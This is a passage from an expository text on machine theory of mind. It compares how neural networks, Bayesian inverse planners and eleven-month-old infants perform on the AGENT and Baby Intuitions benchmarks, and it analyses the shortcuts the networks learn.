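Rabinowitz and colleagues withheld a whole kind of event from a ToMnet by training it without swaps. Most tests of such observers withhold only individual agents. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues used the stricter kind of test much more widely in *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark of computer-generated 3D animations. The name stands for Action, Goal, Efficiency, coNstraint and uTility. Shu and colleagues thought it unclear whether networks that predict agents learn the principles behind human reasoning, such as that agents take efficient routes to what they want.

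Suppose an observer has trained on agents that walk round walls and climb ramps. In the test, a chasm separates an agent from its favourite object, and the bridge across is off to the left. An observer that represents the agent's goal can predict that it will go left, but one that has learned separate regularities about walls and ramps has none that applies to a chasm. Testing the observers on a new agent with the same walls and ramps wouldn't distinguish between them.

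Neither success nor failure on such a test is conclusive, however. The observer might succeed because a simple rule happens to cover the new situation as well as the old ones. It might also identify the agent's goal correctly but fail because it hasn't learned what a bridge is for. Shu and colleagues dealt with the first problem by designing trials in which particular rules would fail. The second is harder to deal with, and most of the argument about their results concerns it.

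### Four scenarios, thirteen types of trial

Shu and colleagues made 9,240 videos in ThreeDWorld, a simulator of physical scenes. The generator combines seven object shapes with six kinds of obstacle: walls, doors, ramps, platforms, chasms and bridges. Each trial begins with one or more familiarisation videos that show how an agent behaves. In the test video that follows, the agent either acts as expected from its earlier behaviour or does something surprising. This is the violation-of-expectation method from infant research. Shu and colleagues used ratings from adults to check that people's expectations agreed with the design.

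AGENT has 3,360 trials: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The training and validation trials contain only expected endings, so a network has to learn what agents normally do and then find the senseless ending harder to predict. If it had examples of both kinds of ending, it could instead learn to sort videos into sensible and senseless ones.

The first scenario, goal preferences, derives from Woodward's two-toy experiment. An agent goes to one of two objects in the familiarisation video, and in the test it goes to either the same object or the other one. The four types of trial differ in how hard the objects are to reach.

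| Familiarisation | Test | Would "expect the easier object" succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally hard to reach | Both equally hard to reach | Half the time |
| Both equally hard to reach | Preferred object easier | Yes |
| Preferred object harder | Both equally hard to reach | Half the time |
| Preferred object harder | Preferred object easier | Yes |

An observer that ignored preferences and always expected the agent to take the easier object would score 75 per cent in this scenario if the four types were equally common. A decent average can therefore hide a complete failure to learn about preferences, so the results need to be examined separately for each type. Only the two types with equal costs in the test require knowing the agent's preference.

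The second scenario, action efficiency, has a single object and an obstacle that changes between familiarisation and test. In the simplest type, an agent detours around the obstacle to reach the object. The obstacle then disappears, and the agent either goes straight to the object, as expected, or repeats the detour. In the other three types, the obstacle moves out of the way, becomes lower, or gains a door. An observer that predicted the agent would repeat its earlier path would fail, but one that predicted the path closest to a straight line would probably do well on all four types without taking obstacles into account.

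In the fifth type, the obstacle is narrow in the familiarisation video and wide in the test, so the agent's old path would now go through the obstacle. The agent takes that path anyway in the surprising video and makes a longer detour in the expected one. The impossible path is more direct, so the straight-line rule now gives the wrong answer. Mao and colleagues say this type is meant to ensure that a model doesn't simply ignore constraints.

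This is also the most revealing type to leave out of training. A straight-line observer trained on the other four would score close to zero on it, much worse than guessing. A score near 50 per cent might mean only that the observer was guessing, but a score far below 50 would show that it was consistently applying a wrong rule from the other types. The design doesn't exclude every wrong rule, though. In both the simplest type and the fifth, the surprising agent repeats its old path, so an observer that had learned only that agents never take the same path twice could pass both.

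In the third scenario, unobserved constraints, the observer instead has to infer the surroundings from the agent's path. The agent takes a curved path behind a screen that hides part of the scene. When the hidden part comes into view, it contains either a barrier, which explains the curve, or nothing, which leaves the curve unexplained. An observer could pass by associating curved paths with barriers, without considering why an agent would take a detour. A second type of trial therefore puts a barrier in both videos and varies whether it has an opening. The detour makes sense only if the agent couldn't have gone straight through, and associating curves with barriers no longer distinguishes the two videos.

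The last scenario concerns trade-offs between cost and reward. The familiarisation videos show which obstacles the agent will cross for each of two objects, and the test offers it both. If a high wall costs the agent 3 units of effort, and it climbs the wall for the blue object but gives up when the red one is behind it, then

$$R_{\text{blue}}-3>0>R_{\text{red}}-3$$

so blue is worth more to it than red, although it has never had to choose between them. Infants can make this inference from how much effort an agent will spend. In one type of trial the two objects are equally hard to reach in the test, and in the other the preferred object is easier. The easier-object rule would again earn 75 per cent over the two types.

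A second shortcut looks plausible here. Suppose each object appears once behind a low wall and once behind a high one, and the agent reaches the blue object both times but the red one only once. An observer that expected the agent to choose the object it had reached more often would be right without considering effort. A test could defeat this rule by showing the agent crossing the high wall once for blue and the low wall several times for red.

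### A network with a map of the scene

Shu and colleagues tested two models. One of them, ToMnet-G, adapts ToMnet to 3D scenes. The original ToMnet received a board of squares, which has no natural counterpart in a continuous world with ramps and bridges. ToMnet-G instead represents each moment as a graph (the G in its name), which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes are the agent, the objects and the obstacles, each with its type, its colour and the box of space it occupies, so the network doesn't have to find the objects in raw pixels.

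*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) describes the edges as connecting the agent's node to all the others, so no edge directly represents that a wall stands in front of an object. The network must infer this from their positions.

A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, turns these scenes into vectors. A recurrent network then reads the vectors for each familiarisation video in order, and ToMnet-G pools the results into a character embedding. From this and the start of the test video, it predicts a small displacement of the agent, adds that to the agent's position, and repeats the calculation from the new position:

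$$\hat{x}_{t+1}=\hat{x}_t+\Delta x$$

The predicted positions form a complete path. ToMnet-G's surprise is the distance between that path and the one the agent takes in the test video.

Training reduces the squared error of the predicted path. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average never happens. If agents go round the left and right ends of a wall equally often, the average path goes through the middle of the wall. This training could therefore lead an observer to predict an impossible path even if it had learned that agents can't pass through walls. The original ToMnet avoided this problem by predicting probabilities.

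### A planner with a physics engine

BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) is an inverse planner of the kind described at the start, with a simulated physical world added. In developmental psychology, "core knowledge" means basic expectations that infants seem to have very early, such as that solid things don't pass through each other.

The model first needs a 3D description of the scene. It then considers different settings for what the agent finds rewarding and costly. For each setting $\varphi$, a planner works with a physics engine to produce the path $\hat{\Gamma}_\varphi$ that such an agent would take. The closer this path is to the observed path $\Gamma$, the more probable the setting becomes. In outline,

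$$P(\varphi\mid\Gamma_{\text{fam}})\propto P(\varphi)\,e^{-\beta D(\Gamma_{\text{fam}},\,\hat{\Gamma}_\varphi)},\qquad r=\sum_\varphi P(\varphi\mid\Gamma_{\text{fam}})\,D(\Gamma_{\text{test}},\hat{\Gamma}_\varphi)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two paths, $\beta$ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against a setting, and $r$ is the surprise. In the second formula the planner works out its paths afresh for the test scene.

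For example, suppose the agent prefers either blue or red, with equal probability beforehand, and $\beta$ is 1. In the familiarisation video, its path lies 0.5 units from the path it would take if it preferred blue and 3.5 units from the path it would take if it preferred red. The probability that it prefers blue rises to 95 per cent. In the test, suppose the path to each object lies 0.5 units from the plan of an agent that prefers that object and 4.5 units from the plan of an agent that prefers the other object. The surprise is then about 0.7 if the agent goes to blue and about 4.3 if it goes to red.

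Like any inverse planner, BIPaCK attributes goals by construction, so it shows how an observer that certainly does so performs on these trials.

### Scoring a pair of videos

The two models measure surprise on different scales, and people use a third. Shu and colleagues therefore compare ratings only within a set of test videos that share the same familiarisation. If there are $N_+$ surprising videos with ratings $r_i^+$ and $N_-$ expected ones with ratings $r_j^-$, then

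$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\big[r_i^+>r_j^-\big]$$

This is the share of pairs in which the surprising video has the higher rating. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

The measure is sensible for comparing models with people, but it gives full credit for weak predictions. For example, if one object is one unit to the agent's left and another is one unit to its right, an observer that gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.55 has an average prediction 0.1 units to the right. That is 0.9 units from the right-hand object and 1.1 from the left-hand one. If the agent prefers the right-hand object, the observer gets the same credit as if it had been certain. High accuracy therefore shows only that an observer tends to favor the correct object, and a score at chance is more damaging because even a slight tendency would have earned credit.

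### Where the network falls to chance

The models trained under five regimes, which differ in what is new in the test.

| Training set | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| All thirteen types | Only the particular trials |
| One type left out | The left-out type |
| One scenario left out | All types in that scenario |
| One type only | Every other type |
| One scenario only | The other three scenarios |

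With all the types in training, ToMnet-G put most pairs in the right order. It generalised much less well to types and scenarios left out of its training. Shu and colleagues found that it did well on some of these but no better than chance on others, ordering half the pairs or fewer correctly. BIPaCK also made mistakes, but Mao and colleagues report that it outperformed ToMnet-G in almost all conditions.

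Mao and colleagues write that ToMnet-G, once trained, can predict only within the same layout of the same scenario. This is a little harsh, since it did generalise to some of the left-out types. But we would expect a network that relied on shortcuts to succeed on some of them too. The easier-object rule, for instance, would carry over perfectly from one goal-preference type to another as long as the preferred object was easier to reach in both tests.

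The failures are more informative. The agents pursue objects in the same way in the complete and leave-one-out regimes, and the observer has the same architecture. If ToMnet-G had predicted actions by representing a goal and the effort needed to reach it, removing one type of trial from training should have made little difference, because it would have learned the same thing from the other types. Its good performance in the complete regime must therefore have depended at least partly on regularities specific to particular types. This is better evidence that the observer learned the generator's statistics than anything in the original ToMnet experiments with planners, which always tested the observer on the kinds of board it had trained on.

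The results from the two regimes with the narrowest training should count for less. If the 1,920 training trials are spread evenly, each type has about 148, so a network trained on only one type has seen very little. The original ToMnet had nearly 17,000 times as many training cases as AGENT has in total. A network may well need more than 148 examples to learn that objects have weight and walls are solid, and a person who had seen only one kind of obstacle might hesitate at the next.

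### The objection that BIPaCK has the answers built in

BIPaCK doesn't have to learn about walls, because its programmers gave it a planner, a physics engine and the idea that agents weigh rewards against costs. Together these cover most of what the trials test. ToMnet-G had to learn all this from videos of agents moving about. It is unsurprising that BIPaCK handles a new obstacle well, since its physics engine already contains the obstacle's behaviour. Mao and colleagues add that BIPaCK requires an accurate reconstruction of the 3D scene and a built-in account of its physics, neither of which will always be available in real life.

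The comparison therefore can't show that inverse planning is a better way to *learn* about agents. It does show that the trials have a consistent solution, since a single procedure with the same assumptions throughout does well across the scenarios. Arbitrary expected endings are therefore not the reason ToMnet-G fails on left-out types.

But the comparison leaves the cause of those failures open. ToMnet-G may have failed to represent goals, or it may have represented them but lacked the physics needed to predict paths from them. Someone who knows that an agent wants the ball, but believes the agent can walk through walls, will predict the wrong path in the wide-obstacle trials despite having the goal right. Giving the network the physics could separate these two explanations. For each test scene, a physics engine would list the possible paths to each object and the effort each requires,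 and the network would only have to learn which path a given agent takes. If its accuracy still fell to chance on a left-out type, a lack of physics could not be the reason.

The generator moves the agents according to rules that the researchers wrote by hand, so the agents look like efficient planners but may not plan at all. A network trained on their paths learns those rules and their peculiarities, while BIPaCK bases its predictions on the paths its own planner would produce. Comparing two videos made by the same generator reduces this problem, because peculiarities that both videos share shouldn't affect which one seems more surprising. But an observer could still reproduce the hand-written rules for each type of trial and be entirely right about these agents without attributing any goal to them. ToMnet-G may have done this, and only the tests on left-out types revealed it.

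Shu and colleagues argue in *AGENT* that to pass the tests at a human level, a model must either learn or have built in a representation of how agents plan, one that combines rewards and costs with basic knowledge of objects and physics. But they tested only one planner, which had this knowledge and did well, and one network, which lacked it and did badly. That suggests the representation is necessary but doesn't rule out some other way to reach the same accuracy.

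### How different the left-out types really are

Gandhi and colleagues, who developed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark at about the same time, think AGENT's splits are too easy. They call the differences between its training and test sets relatively minor, and point out that it never includes more than one agent to keep track of, an unreachable goal, an action taken only as a means to something else, or an irrational agent. Bortoletto and colleagues repeat the criticism.

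If they are right, ToMnet-G looks worse, because its performance fell to chance even on small differences, and a pass by another model would be weaker evidence. An observer might cope with a wider wall or a new door and still attribute the same preferences to every agent, and AGENT has no trials that would reveal this. But AGENT includes hidden barriers and trade-offs between effort and reward, which the other benchmark lacks, and its continuous 3D scenes contain a greater variety of obstacles than a maze of walls. Gandhi and colleagues regarded the two benchmarks as complementary and hoped researchers would test new models on both.

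That hope has had limited success. Bortoletto and colleagues built a neural model that also uses a graph of the scene, with edges representing spatial relations such as adjacency or alignment. It would have been a natural candidate for testing on AGENT, since these edges supply some of the information that ToMnet-G had to work out from positions. They tested it only on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which they chose partly because it was more accessible. When they and Mao and colleagues discuss performance on AGENT, they still refer to ToMnet-G and BIPaCK. Those results date from 2021 and concern a network trained on fewer than 2,000 trials, so they don't show how a large model pretrained on ordinary video would do.

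Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four vision-language models, which take images and text as input, open-ended questions about intentions in 30 images. GPT-4 did best, and the models often had trouble with complex scenes such as bullying or cheating. The smaller models sometimes named the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues. A test with one picture and one right answer can't detect this unless someone also checks the model's reasons. AGENT's paired videos could detect some of these cases, but only if the wrong cue led the model to expect the surprising ending.

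## The same tests given to infants and to networks

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) gives infants and neural networks the same videos, whereas AGENT relied on ratings from adults. BIB's developers conclude that the networks lack expectations about agents that infants already have. The results support this for one of the benchmark's six infant tasks. On four of the others, the infants showed no clear expectation either.

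### Eight demonstrations and two endings

Gandhi and colleagues' videos show simple shapes moving around a ten-by-ten grid, seen from above. Each episode begins with eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently. A test trial follows, with one of two endings. The expected ending fits the agent's goal but looks different from the earlier trials, while the unexpected ending looks much like them but makes no sense given the goal. An observer that judged by appearance would therefore tend to find the expected ending more surprising.

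The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of endings for each of five questions.

- **Does the agent want an object or a place?** This is Woodward's toy experiment in a maze. The agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap. It should follow the object.
- **Whose preference is it?** An agent keeps choosing the same object, this time in widely varying places. Then either this agent or a new one goes to the other object. Only the familiar agent's choice should be surprising, because nobody has seen what the new one likes.
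- **Can the agent get there?** The agent abandons its usual object for the other one. This is surprising if the usual object is still within reach, but not if walls now surround it.
- **Is an action only a means?** A green barrier surrounds the object, so the agent fetches a key, puts it in a lock to remove the barrier, and goes to the object. In the test, it should fetch the key only if the barrier is in its way.
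- **Does the agent move efficiently?** An agent takes a detour round a barrier, which then moves or disappears. Taking an unnecessarily long path is now surprising. Another agent took the same curved paths when there was no barrier, so a long path from that agent should be less surprising.

The networks first train on 28,000 background episodes, all with expected endings. These episodes contain most of what appears in the evaluation, but in different combinations, and none include inefficient agents.

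| Background task | Episodes | What a network can learn | What changes in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in a maze | 10,000 | How agents get round barriers | There are two objects, or the barriers change before the test |
| Two objects beside the agent | 10,000 | Agents keep choosing the same object wherever it is | The agent has to travel to the objects |
| One object, with a change of agent | 4,000 | A new agent can take over | There are two objects, and the new agent appears only in the test |
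| A green barrier round the agent | 4,000 | A key and lock remove the barrier | The barrier is round the object |

To predict the agent's path after the swap, for example, a network must combine what it learned about mazes from the first task with what it learned about preferences from the second. This avoids one problem with AGENT, where a network might fail only because it had never seen a bridge.

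### How the first networks did

Gandhi and colleagues adapted ToMnet's design for three baseline networks. Each encodes the familiarisation trials as a character embedding and combines it with the current frame of the test video. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next move using behaviour cloning (BC), which means learning to reproduce recorded actions. BC-MLP samples separate moments from the familiarisation trials without using their order, while BC-RNN processes the trials as sequences. Video-RNN also processes sequences but predicts the whole next frame.

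A network's surprise at a video is its largest prediction error at any step. As with AGENT, the score is the percentage of pairs that the network ranks correctly by surprise, and guessing scores 50%.

| Test | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Whose preference | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Usual object out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficient path against the old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
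| Efficient path against a longer one taking equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficient against inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key, with no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Key, with a barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key, with a barrier sometimes in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

BC-MLP scored 26.3 on the swap, much worse than guessing. In about three quarters of the pairs, its surprise score was higher when the agent followed its object than when the agent returned to the old place. This matches the observer in Woodward's experiment that tracks the left side instead of the ball. BC-MLP's training doesn't obviously explain this result, since the agents there followed their preferred object to different places.

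The other two networks scored close to chance because they predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object. Gandhi and colleagues had made sure that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther away, so this rule does no better than guessing. They find the failure striking because the networks had learned the training task with two nearby objects. They suggest that the longer familiarisation trials in the evaluation may have been too unlike the short ones in training. If so, what the networks had learned about preferences worked only for short journeys.

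A network that doesn't track preferences can't attach them to individual agents, which explains the scores near 50 on the second question. It can still do well on the third if it has learned only that agents go to objects and can't pass through walls. When one object is walled in, it confidently and correctly predicts that the agent will go to the other. When both are within reach, its prediction is less certain, so its error tends to be larger. It therefore gets many pairs right without having learned which object the agent prefers. Even so, Video-RNN frequently predicted that the agent would go to the walled-in object.

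The efficiency scores are nearly perfect, but these trials contain only one object, so the agent's destination is always clear, and the first background task teaches the networks to expect the shortest path to it. Video-RNN's score against the old path fell from 99.2 to 66.3 when it was trained and tested on 3D renderings of the same episodes, probably because movement in depth is harder to predict from pixels.

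After eight trials, Video-RNN did not usefully distinguish agents that had moved efficiently from those that had wandered. It expected both to move efficiently. The training loss encourages this apparent failure to learn from evidence, because every agent in the background episodes is efficient. Video-RNN can't infer from its observations a kind of behavior that was absent from its training population. The same is true of the observer trained on random agents when it meets one that alternates between left and right.

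The three tests involving a key reveal a shortcut, which is to always expect the agent to go straight to the object. A network that does this will be right whenever the barrier is absent or harmless. In the last test, the agent fetches the key in both videos but needs it in only one. The shortcut makes both videos equally surprising, so the scores fall towards 50.

### What eleven-month-olds expected

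In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested infants on clear examples of the same episodes. They ran the sessions over Zoom and asked caretakers to keep their eyes closed. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and an experimenter who didn't know which ending was showing timed how long the infant kept looking.

The first experiment tested 26 infants, averaging 11.1 months old, on only the swap and the basic efficiency task, with 24 sessions of each. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in both tasks. The second experiment tested 58 infants of the same age and followed a preregistered plan. It covered six tasks because the researchers treated efficient and inefficient agents separately. Between 47 and 49 infants contributed to each task, and 32 completed all six. In the table, p is the probability of finding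 a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants looked equally long at both endings on average.

| Task in the second experiment | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Object or place | Looked longer at the unexpected ending | 0.049 |
| Whose preference | No clear difference, with a tendency in the opposite direction | 0.071 |
| Usual object out of reach | No difference | 0.891 |
| Efficient agent | Looked longer at the unexpected ending | 0.008 |
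| Inefficient agent | No clear difference | 0.119 |
| Key and barrier | No difference | 0.853 |

The result for the swap is only just significant, and it wouldn't be significant after a correction for testing six tasks. But it is more credible than it would be alone, because it agrees with the first experiment, where p was 0.040, and with Woodward's original finding.

Earlier experiments with other displays found most of these abilities in infants, so the four null results don't show that infants lack them. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons for the results. The new agent appeared only in the ending that was supposed to be unsurprising, and its novelty may have held the infants' attention. In the out-of-reach task, the walls changed between familiarisation and test, so the infants may have thought the test was happening somewhere else. The key and lock were unfamiliar, whereas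 infants in earlier studies had either known how the tool worked or had a chance to handle it.

These explanations are reasonable, but they make it harder to use infants as the standard on those four tasks. If an infant can fail because the maze has changed or the key is mysterious, a network's failure may also have little to do with whether it attributes goals.

### Where the infants and the networks differ

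Stojnić and colleagues ran the three baseline designs on the infants' videos, with five training runs of each. On the basic efficiency task, the networks distinguished the endings even more strongly than the infants did. On the swap, the infants expected the agent to follow the object, BC-MLP expected it to return to the old place, and the other two networks had no useful expectation. This is the clearest difference in the study. (BC-RNN had also done rather badly on the background task about preferences, so in these runs it may have had little to generalise.)

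The results for inefficient agents are harder to interpret because the two BIB papers describe the networks' mistake in opposite ways. Gandhi and colleagues report that the networks wrongly expected efficiency from agents that had behaved inefficiently. Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks expected efficiency only from agents that had behaved efficiently, whereas the infants expected it from both kinds of agent.

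The tests seem to differ. The original shows an efficient and an inefficient agent both taking a long path and compares the surprise at each. The infant version apparently shows an inefficient agent taking either a long path or a direct one. Both descriptions could be true if eight trials of strange behaviour made a network's predictions worse whatever the agent did next.

The claim that infants expect everyone to be efficient in a new maze is also less well supported than it sounds. Infants didn't look significantly longer when the inefficient agent took the long path. Stojnić and colleagues infer the expectation partly because they found no significant difference between this task and the efficient one, but a study of about 50 infants could easily miss such a difference. If infants do have this expectation, the original scoring would count it as a mistake.

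The researchers also put looking times and network surprise on a common scale and calculated the typical gap between the infants and each network over the six tasks. It was 0.30 for Video-RNN, 0.32 for BC-RNN and 0.49 for BC-MLP. An imaginary observer with no expectations, equally surprised by both endings of every task, had a gap of only 0.14, so it resembled the infants more closely than any of the networks did. This is partly because the infants' own differences between endings were small. Resemblance to infants on this measure is therefore poor evidence of goal attribution.

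### A video transformer that follows the object

In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a different kind of network, a video transformer, on the same background episodes. It picks out the three patches of each frame that changed most since the previous one, compares them across the episode, and predicts both the agent's next position and the next frame. Bortoletto and colleagues later developed IRENE, the model mentioned earlier that represents a scene as a graph. It builds the graph from data files that list every shape and its position, so it doesn't have to find the shapes in the video.

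The table gives both networks' scores, using the largest error as the measure of surprise.

| Test | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|
| Object or place | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Whose preference | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual object out of reach | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient path against the old path | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficient path against a longer one taking equal time | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Efficient against inefficient agent | 34.1 | 85.7 |
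| Key, with no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Key, with a barrier not in the way | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Key, with a barrier sometimes in the way | 64.2 | 83.5 |

The video transformer usually expected the agent to follow its object, as infants do. This removes the clearest difference between infants and networks, at least in the direction of the effect. It also shows that the background episodes contain enough information to learn this expectation, so the earlier networks' failure on the swap wasn't inevitable.

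Hein and Diepold then removed parts of the familiarisation video to find out what the prediction depended on. One trial worked almost as well as eight. In just over half of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames of that trial, when the agent arrives at the object. A rule such as "the agent will go to whatever it reached last time", which works well for these agents, would fit these results.

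But the transformer applied the preference to the wrong agents. It was no better than chance at distinguishing the familiar agent from a new one, and in 27.9 per cent of cases it drew the familiar agent in its predicted frame even though the input showed the new one. The background task with a change of agent has only one object, so both agents always go to the same place. A network could easily learn from this that the agent's identity doesn't matter.

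The tests involving a key give the clearest evidence that the transformer had learned the generator's statistics. It scored 92.6 on these tests when measured by average error over a whole video, but its predicted frames often made no sense. It usually predicted that the key would vanish at the first step, before the agent had collected it. In 47 per cent of cases, it gave some probability to the agent reaching the key in one step, even though the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end, although nobody had put the key in the lock.

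All three mistakes accurately describe the background episodes, where the key is always beside the agent and the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches the object. Hein and Diepold conclude that the network had associated the barrier's disappearance with the agent's first and last steps instead of with the key, a problem that the score alone would not have shown.

They also argue that the transformer's low score on inefficient agents is closer to the infants' behaviour than a high score would be. A long path produced more surprise in the transformer when the agent had been inefficient all along than when it had been efficient. They attribute the extra surprise to uncertainty about a kind of agent absent from training, rather than to a principle that agents are rational.

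#### IRENE's different pattern

IRENE's strengths are nearly the opposite. Bortoletto and colleagues say that it can bind preferences to specific agents, and its score of 74.9 on that test was the best by a neural network. Yet it was at chance on whether agents prefer objects or places. The two results are compatible because the objects move around during familiarisation in the first test but stay in roughly the same places in the second. IRENE may recognise a preference for an object when location can't explain the agent's choices, but not assume one when it can.

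The network's results with the key also don't fit a full understanding of means and ends. It did well when the barrier was sometimes in the way, but was close to chance when a barrier was present and harmless. It may have associated barriers with a trip to the key without reliably detecting whether they blocked anything.

Bortoletto and colleagues also studied how the choice of background tasks affected the results, and found that IRENE performed best when trained on all four. Training on one kind of task didn't necessarily help with the similar evaluation task, while training on an unrelated task sometimes did. This would be odd if each background task taught the ability it is named after.

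### The Bayesian solution

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) took the inverse-planning approach in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their model, HBToM, infers each agent's lasting preferences $\theta$ and efficiency $\beta$, as well as its goal $g$ in each trial. "Hierarchical" means that the model uses the agent's goal in one trial as evidence about its preferences, and uses those preferences to predict its goal in the next.

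The preferences start out equal. If an agent has gone to object $k$ in $c_k$ of $M$ trials, and there are $G$ objects, the probability that it will go there next is

$$P(g=k)=\frac{c_k+1}{M+G}$$

This is the same kind of counting rule that was ideal for ToMnet's random agents, but it counts goals instead of movements. If an agent has chosen the same one of two objects in all eight trials, the rule gives a 90 per cent chance that it will choose that object again. For a new agent, each object has a 50 per cent chance. If walls surround an object, the model excludes it and rescales the other probabilities.

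A planner then converts goals into movements:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal from position $s$ if the agent starts with action $a$. On open ground, this cost is two higher after a step directly away from the goal than after a step towards it. The step towards the goal is about five times as likely as the step away at the model's highest efficiency, $\beta=0.8$, but only about one and a half times as likely at its lowest, $\beta=0.2$. Eight wandering trials therefore lower the estimate of $\beta$, which makes another long path less surprising.

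HBToM measures surprise by how much the test trial changes its beliefs about the agent's goal and efficiency, and by how improbable the observations are. If a familiar agent clearly goes to its usual object, the probability of that goal rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.1. The change is about 0.9 if the familiar agent goes to the other object, and about 0.5 if a new agent goes to either object. These changes alone are enough to correctly attribute the preference to the familiar agent and not to the new one.

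It scored 99.7 on the swap test, 99.2 on the test of whose preference it is, and 99.7 on the test with objects out of reach. Its scores ranged from 94.9 to 97.2 on the efficiency tests and from 97.0 to 99.7 on the key tests. It did slightly worse than the networks on some of the simpler tests.

#### What the model is given

HBToM receives a list of the shapes and their positions, and the identity of the agent in each trial. It also has the rules for moving and using the key, a search algorithm that finds the best routes, and the assumption that agents have preferences and vary in efficiency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this takes more design work than a neural network, and that the work grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

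HBToM assumes that goals are objects, never places, and this assumption matters more than its others for the main question. The choice between objects and places is therefore fixed before the first trial. HBToM's near-perfect score on the swap shows that the assumption works well with the rest of the model, but gives no evidence about how an observer could acquire it. A more informative version would allow both kinds of goal and learn from the background episodes which is more common.

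Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tuned how HBToM was scored. They converted its measures of surprise into one plausibility rating, setting part of the conversion by hand and tuning it on 220 additional episodes they had generated. These were similar to the evaluation episodes and included implausible endings. The networks trained only on expected endings and were scored by their ordinary prediction error. Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison for this reason.

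The solution is still not trivial. The model applies the same few variables to every question, with no separate rule for each, and it makes the right distinctions in new mazes. Goal attribution should make both possible. The results don't show whether a network could learn those variables from examples.

### Whether the training was simply too narrow

The background episodes leave out much of what a network would need to learn to attribute goals. They contain no inefficient agents, no distant pairs of objects, and no episode in which two agents have different goals, and the key is always nearby. A network that fails after this training might have learned to attribute goals from a more varied population of agents.

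This is a good objection to the claim that neural networks can't learn goals, and the video transformer's results strengthen it. Trained on the same episodes as BC-MLP, the transformer learned to expect movement toward an object, while BC-MLP learned to expect movement to a place. The transformer's architecture and its additional training to predict the next frame may both have helped, so the first three scores can't be generalized to all neural networks.

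But the networks that failed still learned something less general than goal attribution, although their narrow training explains why. They had learned about preferences over short distances and about routes over long ones, and an observer that represented the agent's goal should have been able to combine the two. The inefficient agents are a different case, because there the training gave no evidence for the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

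Comparing the infants' eight familiarisation trials with the networks' 28,000 background episodes is also unfair, because the infants had already spent eleven months among people who reach for things in many different places. Gandhi and colleagues intended the background episodes to replace only the short familiarisation in the laboratory, and their rules allow a model to have other training or built-in knowledge. But the neural networks described so far learned about agents from the background episodes alone, and the video transformer has only about 770,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. We can therefore infer little from these results about a large model that has already learned from ordinary video.

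Infants in Woodward-style experiments already distinguish people from inanimate things. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested whether a network needs that distinction before it can learn about goals. They made short picture sequences instead of using BIB. In each sequence, an actor moves to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. Animate actors, such as people and animals, go to the same object in its new place, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, repeat their earlier movement.

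One study compared two systems that were identical except that one received a label for each actor, "animate" or "inanimate", with no explanation of what the label implied. With 320 training examples, the system with labels reached perfect accuracy on new objects, while the system without them reached about 80 per cent. With four times as much data, the system without labels reached only 87 per cent.

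In a harder version, the systems first saw how an actor behaved after one swap and were then tested on the same actor with two new objects. The demonstration gave enough information to identify the kind of actor without a label. The researchers trained both systems on one set of actors, then trained them further for a test with entirely new ones. The system with labels was again perfect, but the one without them scored only 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

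A network can therefore learn that some actors follow objects and apply this to actors it has never encountered. However, its success depended largely on being given labels that distinguished actors with goals from those without, which left it only one rule to learn for each of the two labels. The system without labels had to infer which actors had goals from their behaviour, as ToMnet's character net is supposed to do, and it mostly failed. The task also had no walls and required only an answer of left or right, so it didn't test whether the network could combine a goal with a new route.

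Treger and Ullman list the transformer, IRENE and HBToM as the studies that had attempted BIB. Of these, only HBToM did well on every question. A direct test of the narrow-training explanation would add inefficient agents and distant pairs of objects to the background episodes, but never both in the same episode. If a network then correctly predicted how an inefficient agent would reach a distant object it preferred, the network would have combined a preference with a way of moving that it had learned separately.

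## Evidence from inside the network

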